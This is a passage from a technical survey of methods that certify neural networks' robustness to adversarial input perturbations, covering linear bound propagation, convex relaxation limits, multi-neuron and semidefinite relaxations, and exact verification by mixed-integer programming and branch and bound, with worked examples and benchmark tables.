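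Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify an ℓ1 radius within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true one on every network, where n is the number of neurons.

### The same bound from linear programming

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, derived the same kind of bound differently, by minimising the margin while letting every unstable neuron take any value in its triangle. The constraints are the limits on the input, the equations of the affine layers and the sides of the triangles. These are all linear, so the minimisation is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Every evaluation of the network on an allowed input satisfies the constraints, so the minimum is a lower bound on the margin.

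Solving such a program directly is slow because it has variables for every neuron, and the verifier needs a separate program for each image and rival class. Wong and Kolter use the dual problem instead. Multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them up cancels all the variables, leaving a constant that the margin cannot fall below. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that maximize this constant, but any permitted multipliers give a valid bound.

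They show that a program can compute permitted multipliers by running a modified copy of the network from output to input. This dual network multiplies by the transposed weight matrix of each layer. When a value v arrives at a hidden neuron, the dual network passes on:

- 0 if the neuron is always off (u ≤ 0);
- v if the neuron is always on (l ≥ 0);
- v·u/(u − l) if the neuron is unstable and v is positive;
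- αv if the neuron is unstable and v is negative, where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The neuron's coefficient in backward substitution is −v. When v is positive, this coefficient is negative, so the bound uses the slope of the upper line. When v is negative, the bound uses the slope of the lower line. The final formula also subtracts ε times the ℓ1 norm of the values that reach the input. In the small network, the values arriving at the two hidden neurons are −1 and 1, and the dual bound is 0.25 − |α − 0.75|, as before.

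In the dual problem, the slope α is a weight. The inequality h ≥ αz is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower sides, with weight α on h ≥ z and 1 − α on h ≥ 0. Choosing the best slopes is the same as finding the best weights, so for fixed l and u the best slopes give the linear program's exact minimum.

In the small network, the linear program reaches its minimum of 0.25 at the input (1, −1). At this input, z2 = 2 and the true value of h2 is 2, but h2 can be as high as 2.25 within the triangle. The program's margin is therefore 0.25 below the true margin of 0.5, and no choice of slope can close this gap. This limit applies to every method that relaxes one neuron at a time.

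Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) rather than searching for the best slopes. This choice makes the whole backward pass linear. Fast-Lin uses the same value, and Weng and colleagues note that the two methods compute the same layer bounds.

Wong and Kolter also compared the convex relaxation with layer-by-layer bounds, which let each neuron vary independently as IBP does, on a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. At ℓ∞ radius 0.05, the relaxation enclosed the reachable outputs closely. One output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, but the layer-by-layer method gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47. At radius 0.25 the relaxation was much looser, because more neurons were unstable and their triangles were larger.

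### Optimising the slopes

Fast-Lin and CROWN choose each slope from that neuron's l and u alone. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead adjust all the slopes together to raise the final bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. If L(x′, α) is the linear function that backward substitution produces with slopes α, the task is to find

max over α of min over x′ in the ball of L(x′, α).

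The dual norm gives the inner minimum directly. For the outer maximum, the verifier starts from CROWN's slopes and uses automatic differentiation to compute how the bound changes with each one. It then moves every slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, clips the slopes to the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so if the verifier stops early, the result is still valid but may be looser.

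In the small network, α-CROWN starts from a slope of 1 and a bound of 0. The bound is 0.25 − |α − 0.75|, so lowering the slope toward 0.75 raises the bound. One step to 0.9 gives a bound of 0.1, which already certifies the prediction, and further steps bring the bound closer to 0.25.

For fixed l and u, this search can at best match the linear program. In a deeper network, however, l and u in later layers also come from backward substitution, and they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Adjusting those slopes can tighten l and u, which shrinks the triangles. A linear program has to keep l and u fixed, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

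Xu and colleagues show this in an example where CROWN's slopes gave a much looser bound than the linear program's, but gradient ascent soon produced one tighter than the linear program's. When they built a new linear program from the improved values of l and u, its bound was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's. They say the method is ten to a hundred times as fast as solving a linear program, because all its steps run well on graphics processors (GPUs).

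The joint problem is not convex, so gradient ascent may miss the best slopes, but it works well enough in practice. LeCates and Wu report that α-CROWN underlies α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two verifiers in the 2024 and 2025 editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Both combine α-CROWN with branch and bound.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Backward substitution works for any activation function that has a valid line above it and another below it. Zhang and colleagues give such lines for sigmoid and tanh, which are S-shaped, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. There are three cases:

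- If l ≥ 0, the line through the two ends of the curve lies below it, and any tangent lies above it.
- If u ≤ 0, the line through the two ends lies above the curve, and any tangent lies below it.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve at some point d ≤ 0.

In the third case, the tangent point has no simple formula, so the verifier finds it by binary search. If the point lies outside the interval, the verifier uses the line through the curve's two endpoints instead.

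For a sigmoid on [−2, 2], the upper and lower bounding lines both have a slope of about 0.204, and the vertical distance between them is only 0.055. The interval bound for the same neuron runs from 0.12 to 0.88. The lines are much tighter because they rise with the output as the input z increases.

These functions add little to the running time. On CIFAR-10 networks with six layers of 2,048 neurons, CROWN took 49 seconds per image with ReLU and 60 seconds with tanh.

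### General computation graphs

Many networks are not simple chains of layers. A residual network, for example, has shortcuts that carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it to their output. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended linear bounds to any network that can be written as a loop-free graph of operations. The paper's software library, auto_LiRPA, has a bounding rule for each type of operation and applies the rules in the right order, much as deep learning software computes gradients automatically.

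When an operation's output feeds into several others, the library adds the coefficients from all of them before processing that operation. Suppose a neuron h reaches the margin with a coefficient of 1 along one path and −1 along another. The sum is 0, so h has no effect and needs no relaxation. Replacing h with the lower line on one path and the upper line on the other would leave an unnecessary error.

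Besides this backward mode, auto_LiRPA has a forward mode, which passes linear bounds in terms of the input from each operation to the next. It also has combinations that need less computation, including one that takes l and u from IBP and runs backward substitution only once, from the output. This avoids the computationally heavy passes for the hidden layers but makes the triangles looser.

The last step of the calculation, minimising a linear function over the allowed inputs, also works for sets other than norm balls. Xu and colleagues apply it to texts in which an attacker may replace up to δ words with listed synonyms. The linear bound is a sum with one term per word, so their program can go through the text one word at a time and record the smallest possible sum for each number of replacements made so far. At each word it either keeps the original or uses the synonym with the smallest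 term. This gives the exact minimum of the linear function without trying every combination of replacements.

They tested this on an ordinarily trained Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, which classified the sentiment of short texts with 82.0% clean accuracy. Its attention layers need bounding rules of their own. The certified accuracies were:

| Method | 1 word replaced | Up to 6 words replaced |
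|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Forward mode | 60.6% | 35.0% |
| Forward mode, then backward from the output | 65.0% | 38.7% |

On an ordinarily trained LSTM, by contrast, none of the three methods certified more than 0.6%.

According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), α,β-CROWN still computes its linear bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, whose bounding rules cover operations such as pooling and trigonometric functions.

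### Luna

Programmers can implement α-CROWN in many ways, and their choices affect both how fast it runs and how tight its bounds are. auto_LiRPA is written in Python, which makes it awkward to build into verifiers written in other languages. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, implements IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN in C++.

Luna first runs IBP to find neurons that are certainly stable, and skips the backward pass for a layer if all its neurons are stable. Gradient ascent on the slopes optimises only the final bound, so a step may loosen the bounds on some hidden neurons, which can make more neurons unstable and worsen later steps. Luna therefore keeps the tightest l and u found so far for each neuron. It still computes the gradient from the latest values, because the slopes that produced a loose bound would otherwise receive no gradient.

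LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025. Both programs took 20 optimisation steps and had 300 seconds per case. On ordinary processors, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 cases and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Luna's output ranges were narrower on average in five benchmark sets, the same in four and wider in two. The largest improvement was about 10%, and where its ranges were wider, the difference was at most 0.22%.

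Luna's biggest gain in speed over auto_LiRPA was on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. Luna finished 170 of the 200 cases, and auto_LiRPA finished 100. On the cases that both finished, Luna took 45 seconds on average and auto_LiRPA took 137. With a GPU, both programs finished every case, in 13 and 25 seconds on average, and their bounds were equally tight.

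For very small networks, most of the difference is start-up time, which is about 0.5 seconds for Luna and 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. However, Luna supports fewer operations. It can bound a sigmoid with fixed lines but cannot yet optimise them, and it has no rule for the softmax function in Transformers.

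## Why one-neuron relaxations stay loose, and tighter ones

On the small network, no choice of slopes raised the lower bound above 0.25, although the true minimum is 0.5. Methods that relax each neuron separately all face such a limit, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) call the convex relaxation barrier in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They show that on trained networks this limit is often far below the true minimum.

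### The best linear program

A one-neuron relaxation replaces each ReLU with a convex region in the plane of z and h. For fixed l and u, every valid region contains the triangle, and minimising the margin over a larger set cannot give a higher minimum. So no one-neuron relaxation can give a better bound than the linear program with full triangles. This limit applies to IBP, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and the dual bound of Wong and Kolter.

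α-CROWN can beat that linear program by tightening l and u, but Salman and colleagues used linear programs for these bounds as well. Layer by layer, they minimised and maximised each neuron's input over the triangles of all earlier layers. No one-neuron method can find tighter values of l and u in the first layer, and the same then follows for each later layer. The final linear program is thus a ceiling for α-CROWN too.

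Salman and colleagues prove that a dual problem that keeps the exact ReLU equations has the same best value as the triangle relaxation, though some researchers had hoped it would do better. For each neuron, the dual minimises a linear function over the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a graph as over the graph's convex hull, which here is the triangle. The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, each with its own convex hull.

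### How much the barrier costs

To measure the gap, they solved the best linear program for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using ordinary training, adversarial training, or training on Wong and Kolter's bound. Every hidden neuron needs its own linear programs, so the experiments required about 100 million of them and took more than 22 years of processor time, spread across 1,000 machines.

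The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact search had up to an hour per image.

| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Certified by Wong and Kolter's bound | Certified by best linear program | Certified by exact search | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 65% | 74% | 87% | 90% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24% | 34% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 29% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
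| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 82% | 83% | 86% | 87% |

At radius 0.03, the best linear program certified 10 percentage points more of the images than the fast bound did. The exact search added another 17 points, and it ran out of time on many of the remaining images. The last row is different because that network was trained to make the triangles fit well.

Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest perturbation that an attack found, using ten images per dataset. The attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. For one small convolutional network on MNIST, the best linear program raised the average certified radius from 0.0150 to 0.0189, while the attack's average radius was 0.0527. A stronger attack might narrow such gaps a little, but weak attacks are unlikely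 to explain most of them. On the network in the last row, where the exact search settled every image, the attack's result was within about one percentage point of the exact one.

They name three sources of the looseness. The relaxation treats the inputs to a layer's neurons as if they filled a box, every unstable neuron adds some error, and loose values of l and u in early layers enlarge the triangles in later ones. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) addresses the third inside branch and bound, using linear constraints to shrink the domain and so tighten the hidden-layer bounds with little computation. The methods below mainly address the first.

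### What the triangles leave out

In the small network, the linear program reaches its minimum of 0.25 at the input (1, −1), with h1 = 0 and h2 = 2.25, although the ReLU's actual output there is h2 = 2. The triangle allows this because the point z2 = 2, h2 = 2.25 is a weighted average of two points on the ReLU's graph, (−1, 0) with weight ¼ and (3, 3) with weight ¾.

Those two points come from the inputs (0, 1) and (2, −1). At both, h1 equals 1, so the same average would give h1 = 1 and a margin of 1.25. The linear program takes h2 from the average and h1 from a different input.

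A joint relaxation averages whole combinations (z1, z2, h1, h2), each produced by a single input. The set of all such averages is the joint convex hull of the two neurons. Because the margin is linear in h1 and h2, the margin of an average is the average of the margins, none of which is below 0.5. The joint hull therefore gives the true minimum of 0.5. The triangles miss some of the joint hull's constraints, such as h2 − h1 ≤ 2.

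The gain depends on using the set of possible pairs (z1, z2), which is a filled, tilted square. If the verifier used only the fact that each value lies between −1 and 3, the joint hull would contain every combination of a point from one triangle with a point from the other, and the bound would still be 0.25.

There is also a way past the barrier that still handles one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU as a function of all the values that feed into it, instead of their weighted sum z alone. In the small network, h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) satisfies

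h2 ≤ x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.5

everywhere in the square. This inequality is not a function of z2, so the triangle cannot contain it. Combined with h1 ≥ x1 + x2, it gives

margin ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.5) + 2.5 = 1.5x2 + 2 ≥ 0.5,

which is again the true minimum. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the verifier adds only those that the current solution violates.

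### Groups of neurons

A joint hull for a whole layer is out of reach, because n unstable neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, instead take small groups of k neurons. Their verifier, kPoly, treats each group as follows:

1. It uses DeepPoly to bound each neuron's input z, and also the sums and differences of these inputs within the group. For three neurons this gives 26 limits.
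2. It cuts the resulting shape into up to 2ᵏ pieces, according to which inputs are positive. On each piece every ReLU is linear.
3. It computes the convex hull of the pieces and adds the hull's sides to the linear program as constraints.

In the small network, the first step bounds z1 + z2 between 0 and 4 and z1 − z2 between −2 and 2. These limits describe the tilted square exactly, so kPoly computes the true joint hull and gives a bound of 0.5.

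On larger networks the effect compounds from layer to layer. Singh and colleagues passed an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.015 through an MNIST network with layers of 200 neurons and measured the volume of the box around its ten outputs. The volume was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ when neurons were relaxed one at a time, 5.1 × 10⁷ in pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ in triples. Going from single neurons to triples shrank each output's range by a factor of about eight on average.

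Computing the hulls is the bottleneck, since an exact computation for four ReLUs takes several minutes. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021), a successor to kPoly, computes hulls slightly larger than the exact ones in less than 50 milliseconds. It cuts the input shape into pieces as kPoly does, but then adds the neurons' outputs one at a time and merges neighbouring pieces after each addition, so most of the computation takes place in fewer dimensions. Müller and colleagues found it best to use the saved time to handle many overlapping groups of three neurons.

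The table shows certified accuracy on the first 1,000 test images and the average time per image. The last column gives an upper limit on the accuracy any sound verifier could certify.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 100, ordinary training | 0.026 | 16.0% (0.3 s) | 44.1% (307 s) | 51.0% (159 s) | 84.2% |
| MNIST, 8 hidden layers of 200, ordinary training | 0.015 | 25.9% (0.9 s) | 50.6% (464 s) | 62.4% (395 s) | 91.1% |
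| MNIST, convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 71.1% (21 s) | 73.6% (40 s) | 77.5% (11 s) | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarial training | 2/255 | 35.9% (4 s) | 39.9% (86 s) | 44.6% (13 s) | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, adversarial training | 2/255 | 42.1% (43 s) | 45.9% (346 s) | 48.3% (176 s) | 61.3% |

The times come from different machines, so small differences between them mean little. The joint constraints also don't account for all of the improvement over DeepPoly. On the first two networks, kPoly and PRIMA also tightened l and u with linear programs and encoded one early layer exactly. Singh and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running kPoly on 100 images for a small convolutional MNIST network. It certified 20 images with single neurons and 35 with groups. It still certified 34 when the groups were chosen at random instead of by the size of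 their triangles.

OptC2V, a linear programming method based on the multi-input relaxation from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, came close to kPoly on the first two networks. It certified 42.9% and 52.8%, but on the deeper one it needed almost an hour per image.

PRIMA also works for sigmoid and tanh, where exact hulls are impractical even for three neurons. On a tanh network with layers of 100 neurons, it certified 52 of 100 MNIST images at radius 0.006, taking 183 seconds per image, while DeepPoly certified 18, taking 0.4 seconds per image.

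By 2021, β-CROWN was already a strong competitor to multi-neuron relaxations. It splits the problem into cases and computes linear bounds on a GPU. On the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table, it certified 46.2% and 49.3% of images, slightly more than PRIMA, in 26 and 164 seconds per image. Müller and colleagues attribute PRIMA's disadvantage largely to its linear programming solver, which ran on CPUs.

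### Semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, relate all neurons to one another without choosing groups. They start by writing h = ReLU(z) as three conditions:

- h(h − z) = 0,
- h ≥ z,
- h ≥ 0.

The first constraint makes h equal to either 0 or z, and the other two require it to be the larger of the two. The bounds l ≤ x ≤ u on an input entry x also have a quadratic form, x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

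The next step is to treat every product of two variables as a new variable. For a network with one hidden layer, let v be the vector containing 1, all inputs and all hidden values, and let P be the matrix vvᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of v. Each condition above is linear in the entries of P. The requirement that P has the form vvᵀ is still not convex, so Raghunathan and colleagues replace it with the weaker requirement that P is positive semidefinite, meaning wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. Every matrix vvᵀ satisfies this, since wᵀvvᵀw = (w·v)² ≥ 0. Minimising a linear function of a positive semidefinite matrix under linear constraints is a semidefinite program, which is convex.

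For each neuron, these conditions imply

h ≤ (z + √Z)/2,

where Z is the quantity that stands for z². If Z were exactly z², the right-hand side would be (z + |z|)/2, which is ReLU(z). The relaxation is loose because Z can be larger than z², and its tightness depends on how well the other constraints hold Z down.

For the second neuron of the small network at z2 = 2, the bounds −1 ≤ z2 ≤ 3 alone would allow Z to be as large as 7 and h2 as large as 2.32, which is looser than the triangle's limit of 2.25. But the constraints on x1 and x2 also limit Z. Solving the whole semidefinite program gives a minimum at z2 ≈ 1.98 and Z ≈ 5.21, where h2 is 2.13 and the lower bound on the margin is 0.37.

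| Relaxation of the small network | Lower bound at radius 1 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles, best linear program | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| Semidefinite | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Each neuron as a function of both inputs | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Joint hull of both neurons | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the triangle relaxation can grow with the network's size. They take a layer with d inputs between −1 and 1, m neurons and random weights of +1 or −1, and bound the largest possible sum of the neurons' outputs. The triangle relaxation, a linear program, gives a bound of at least md/2. The semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the linear program's bound grows like d² and the semidefinite bound like d^1.5.

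They tested the method on 1,000 MNIST images at ℓ∞ radius 0.1:

| Network | Linear program | Semidefinite program | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hidden neurons, trained to limit its gradient | 3% | 80% | 85% |
| 500 hidden neurons, trained on Wong and Kolter's bound | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50, adversarial training | 0% | 82% | 91% |

The semidefinite program certified more images than the linear program, even on the network trained for the linear relaxation. The 0% in the last row overstates the contrast, because the linear program used values of l and u from interval arithmetic, and tighter values would have improved its result. But the semidefinite program certified 82% with the same loose values.

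The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about 5. The matrix P has a row and a column for every input and every neuron. P has about 1.7 million entries for the 500-neuron networks, but it would have more than four billion for the large CIFAR-10 network in the previous table. Standard solvers cannot handle matrices of that size.

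First-order solvers, which improve the bound by repeated gradient steps, avoid the heaviest matrix operations. They made the method applicable to convolutional networks, but it remained slow. According to Müller and colleagues, one such solver, SDP-FO, takes many hours per image and certifies less than β-CROWN.

### What convex relaxations can express

As the section on interval bounds explained, for any continuous function there is a network that approximates it and that IBP can bound as tightly as one likes, but these bounds need not be exact. In 2024, Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that triangles cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. But for every continuous piecewise linear function of a single input, triangles can be exact on a suitable network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in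 Neural Network Certification*, report this result and ask whether joint relaxations do better.

Relaxing a ReLU jointly with other variables gives a tighter bound on max(x1, x2), which can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to reach (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.5. The output bound is then (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.5, which is 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. A relaxation that bounds the ReLU jointly with x2 can limit it to at most 1 − x2, so the output is at most 1. kPoly would still return 1.5, because it groups only unstable neurons and this network has just one.

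Joint relaxations can also be loose, even the strongest possible layer-by-layer one, which takes the exact joint hull of every layer, however wide. Mao and colleagues prove that for any input region and any error, however large, there is a ReLU network on which this relaxation misses the true minimum by at least that much.

The example network has two inputs between −1 and 1. Its first layer maps (−1, −1) to the hidden values (u1, u2) = (2, 0) and maps (−1, 1) to (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which would be 0 at (1, 1). No input produces that pair, and the true minimum is 1. But (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex set that contains those two points also contains it. The bounds for later layers depend only on the convex set, not on which of its points the first layer can produce, so the computed lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying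 the output by a large enough constant makes the error as large as desired.

The small network avoids this problem because it has only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, a relaxation that covered all the layers jointly would be exact, but Mao and colleagues prove that one jointly covering any smaller fixed share of them, even 99%, still has arbitrarily large errors on some networks. The proof takes a network like the one above and inserts many layers between its two halves that pass their values on unchanged, so that no jointly covered block can connect the halves. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks.

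These are worst-case results and do not show how loose joint relaxations are on trained networks. Mao and colleagues also prove that any ReLU network can be rewritten as one that gives the same outputs throughout the input region and that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Triangles have no such guarantee, and the maximum function is a counterexample. The construction adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so it requires already knowing the bounds that the verifier is meant to compute. The result is of interest for training because it shows that suitable networks exist.

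A verifier can be complete with any convex relaxation if it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether an unstable neuron is on or off. With the triangle relaxation, it may have to keep splitting until no unstable neurons remain. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a one-neuron method, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer.

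## Exact answers by splitting into cases

If a verifier fixes every unstable neuron as on or off, the network becomes a linear function of its input, and a linear program can find the lowest margin exactly. Checking every combination therefore settles any certification problem for a ReLU network, but n unstable neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, so exact methods try to rule out large groups at once.

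### Why exact verification is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it is valid. But an algorithm that quickly found a counterexample, or ruled one out, for every network would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that most researchers believe have none.

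The proof turns logical formulas into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, each clause joins three statements with "or", as in "A or not B or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three statements is true, and 0 otherwise.

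Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude these. The formula that Katz and colleagues print for this step also lets through an input of 0.5, but the repair is easy. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. For a formula with n clauses, one can then build a network with

margin = n − (y₁ + … + yₙ) + the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs.

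In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5, the margin is never negative. It is positive at the centre and reaches zero somewhere in the ball exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether the prediction is robust therefore also decides the 3-SAT problem.

Approximate answers can also be hard to compute, as Weng and colleagues proved for ℓ1 radii. Their proof uses the set cover problem, the task of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every item. Earlier work had shown that this minimum number of sets is equally hard to approximate.

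The network has one input for each set, and all inputs start at 0. Raising an input almost to 1 selects its set and adds almost 1 to the ℓ1 distance. The output changes sign only when every item belongs to a selected set, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example is almost exactly the number of sets in the smallest cover. This construction does not work for the ℓ∞ norm, because raising all the inputs adds no more distance than raising one.

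Both theorems concern the worst case over all possible networks, and their proofs use networks built to encode a puzzle. The theorems do not show that a particular trained network is hard to verify at a particular radius. Katz and colleagues point out that solvers for logical formulas face the same worst case and often perform well in practice.

### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It searches for an input that violates the property, using one variable for each neuron's input z and another for its output h. At first it lets the two vary independently. When the current values break the rule h = ReLU(z) for some neuron, it changes z or h and then restores any equations that no longer hold. It splits a neuron into the cases "on" and "off" only after correcting that neuron five times. If every case ends in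 a contradiction, no violating input exists.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

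Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead, taking about 11 minutes per network for one kind and 5 minutes for the other. A property about distant, slower aircraft was much harder to prove. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on the other four. For another property, it found an input on which a network's output differed from the original table.

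The Reluplex paper also tested the robustness of one network around five inputs. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for ℓ∞ radius 0.01 and four hours for radius 0.1. Reluplex was practical only because each split also tightened the bounds on other neurons. After it split about 10% of the neurons, the rest were often all stable.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints are:

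- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z;
- h ≤ ua;
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, these constraints force h to be 0, and if a = 1, they force h to equal z. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe the triangle relaxation. In the small network, for example, a = 0.75 would allow h2 = 2.25 at z2 = 2, the point that caused the linear program's error. Requiring a to be either 0 or 1 excludes that point.

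Stable neurons need no such variable, so finding more of them before the main search leaves fewer variables to search over. Tjeng and colleagues first use IBP, then solve linear programs only for the neurons that IBP cannot prove stable. They also compute the bounds over the perturbation ball instead of over all possible images, which on one network reduced the average time per image from 58 to 3.5 seconds.

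The table shows their results for MNIST networks at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, with a limit of 20 minutes per image for the main search.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | On Wong and Kolter's bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | On Wong and Kolter's bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
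| Two hidden layers of 200 | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer of 500 | On a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

Verification time depends far more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long to verify as the one with 48,064. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with more unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long. Tjeng and colleagues found that the time also depends on how many rival classes simple bounds can rule out before the search begins.

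For the small convolutional network in the second row, the solver settled every test image. It certified 95.62% of them, and the other 4.38% were misclassified or had an adversarial example within the radius. A strong attack had found such failures on only 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier certificates had shown that the share was at most 5.82%.

The largest network they verified was a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 neurons, at radius 8/255. The solver took 15 seconds per image on average and ran out of time on 0.31% of images. But this network had been trained so heavily for certification that its clean accuracy was only 27%. Its certified accuracy was 22%.

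### Branch and bound

General mixed-integer solvers know nothing about neural networks. Most current exact verifiers run their own search, which combines case splitting with the fast bounds from earlier sections:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the prediction is certified.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0.
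3. Compute a new lower bound for each case. The chosen neuron is now linear and needs no relaxation, and other neurons may have become stable.
4. Discard every case with a positive bound.
5. Split the remaining cases again, and stop when none are left or when one of them yields an adversarial example.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The cases form a tree, and discarding a case removes all the combinations below it.

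The small network needs no splitting at radius 1, because its best linear bound is already 0.25. If the constant 2.5 in its margin is replaced by 2.1, every margin falls by 0.4. The true minimum is then 0.1, so the prediction is still robust, but the best linear bound is −0.15. One split on z2 is enough to certify the prediction:

- If z2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and the margin is h1 + 2.1, which is at least 2.1.
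- If z2 ≥ 0, then h2 = z2. Using the lower line h1 ≥ z1, the margin is at least z1 − z2 + 2.1 = 2·x2 + 2.1, which is at least 0.1.

The smaller of the two bounds, 0.1, is the true minimum.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Cutting the square at x2 = 0 gives lower bounds of 0.1 for the lower half and 1.43 for the upper half. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, but halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the bounds for a whole image. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

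For some kinds of perturbation, other splits work better. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who may change up to five pixels by any amount. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. The verifier splits on which pixels the attacker changes, computes linear bounds for large groups of these sets at once, and uses mixed-integer programming only for single sets that are still unsettled. It certified 87% of the test cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 86% on convolutional networks. The strongest earlier verifier certified 43% and 61%.

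### Split constraints in linear bounds

Suppose the verifier had split the modified small network on z1 instead of z2. In the case z1 ≥ 0, h1 equals z1, and backward substitution gives

margin ≥ z1 − 0.75z2 + 1.35 = 0.25x1 + 1.75x2 + 1.35.

The minimum of this function over the square is −0.4, at (0, −1), which is worse than the −0.15 before the split. At that point z1 is −1, so the point lies outside the case z1 ≥ 0. Ordinary linear bound propagation minimises over the whole ball and cannot exclude it. A linear program can include the constraint z1 ≥ 0, but solving one for every case is slow.

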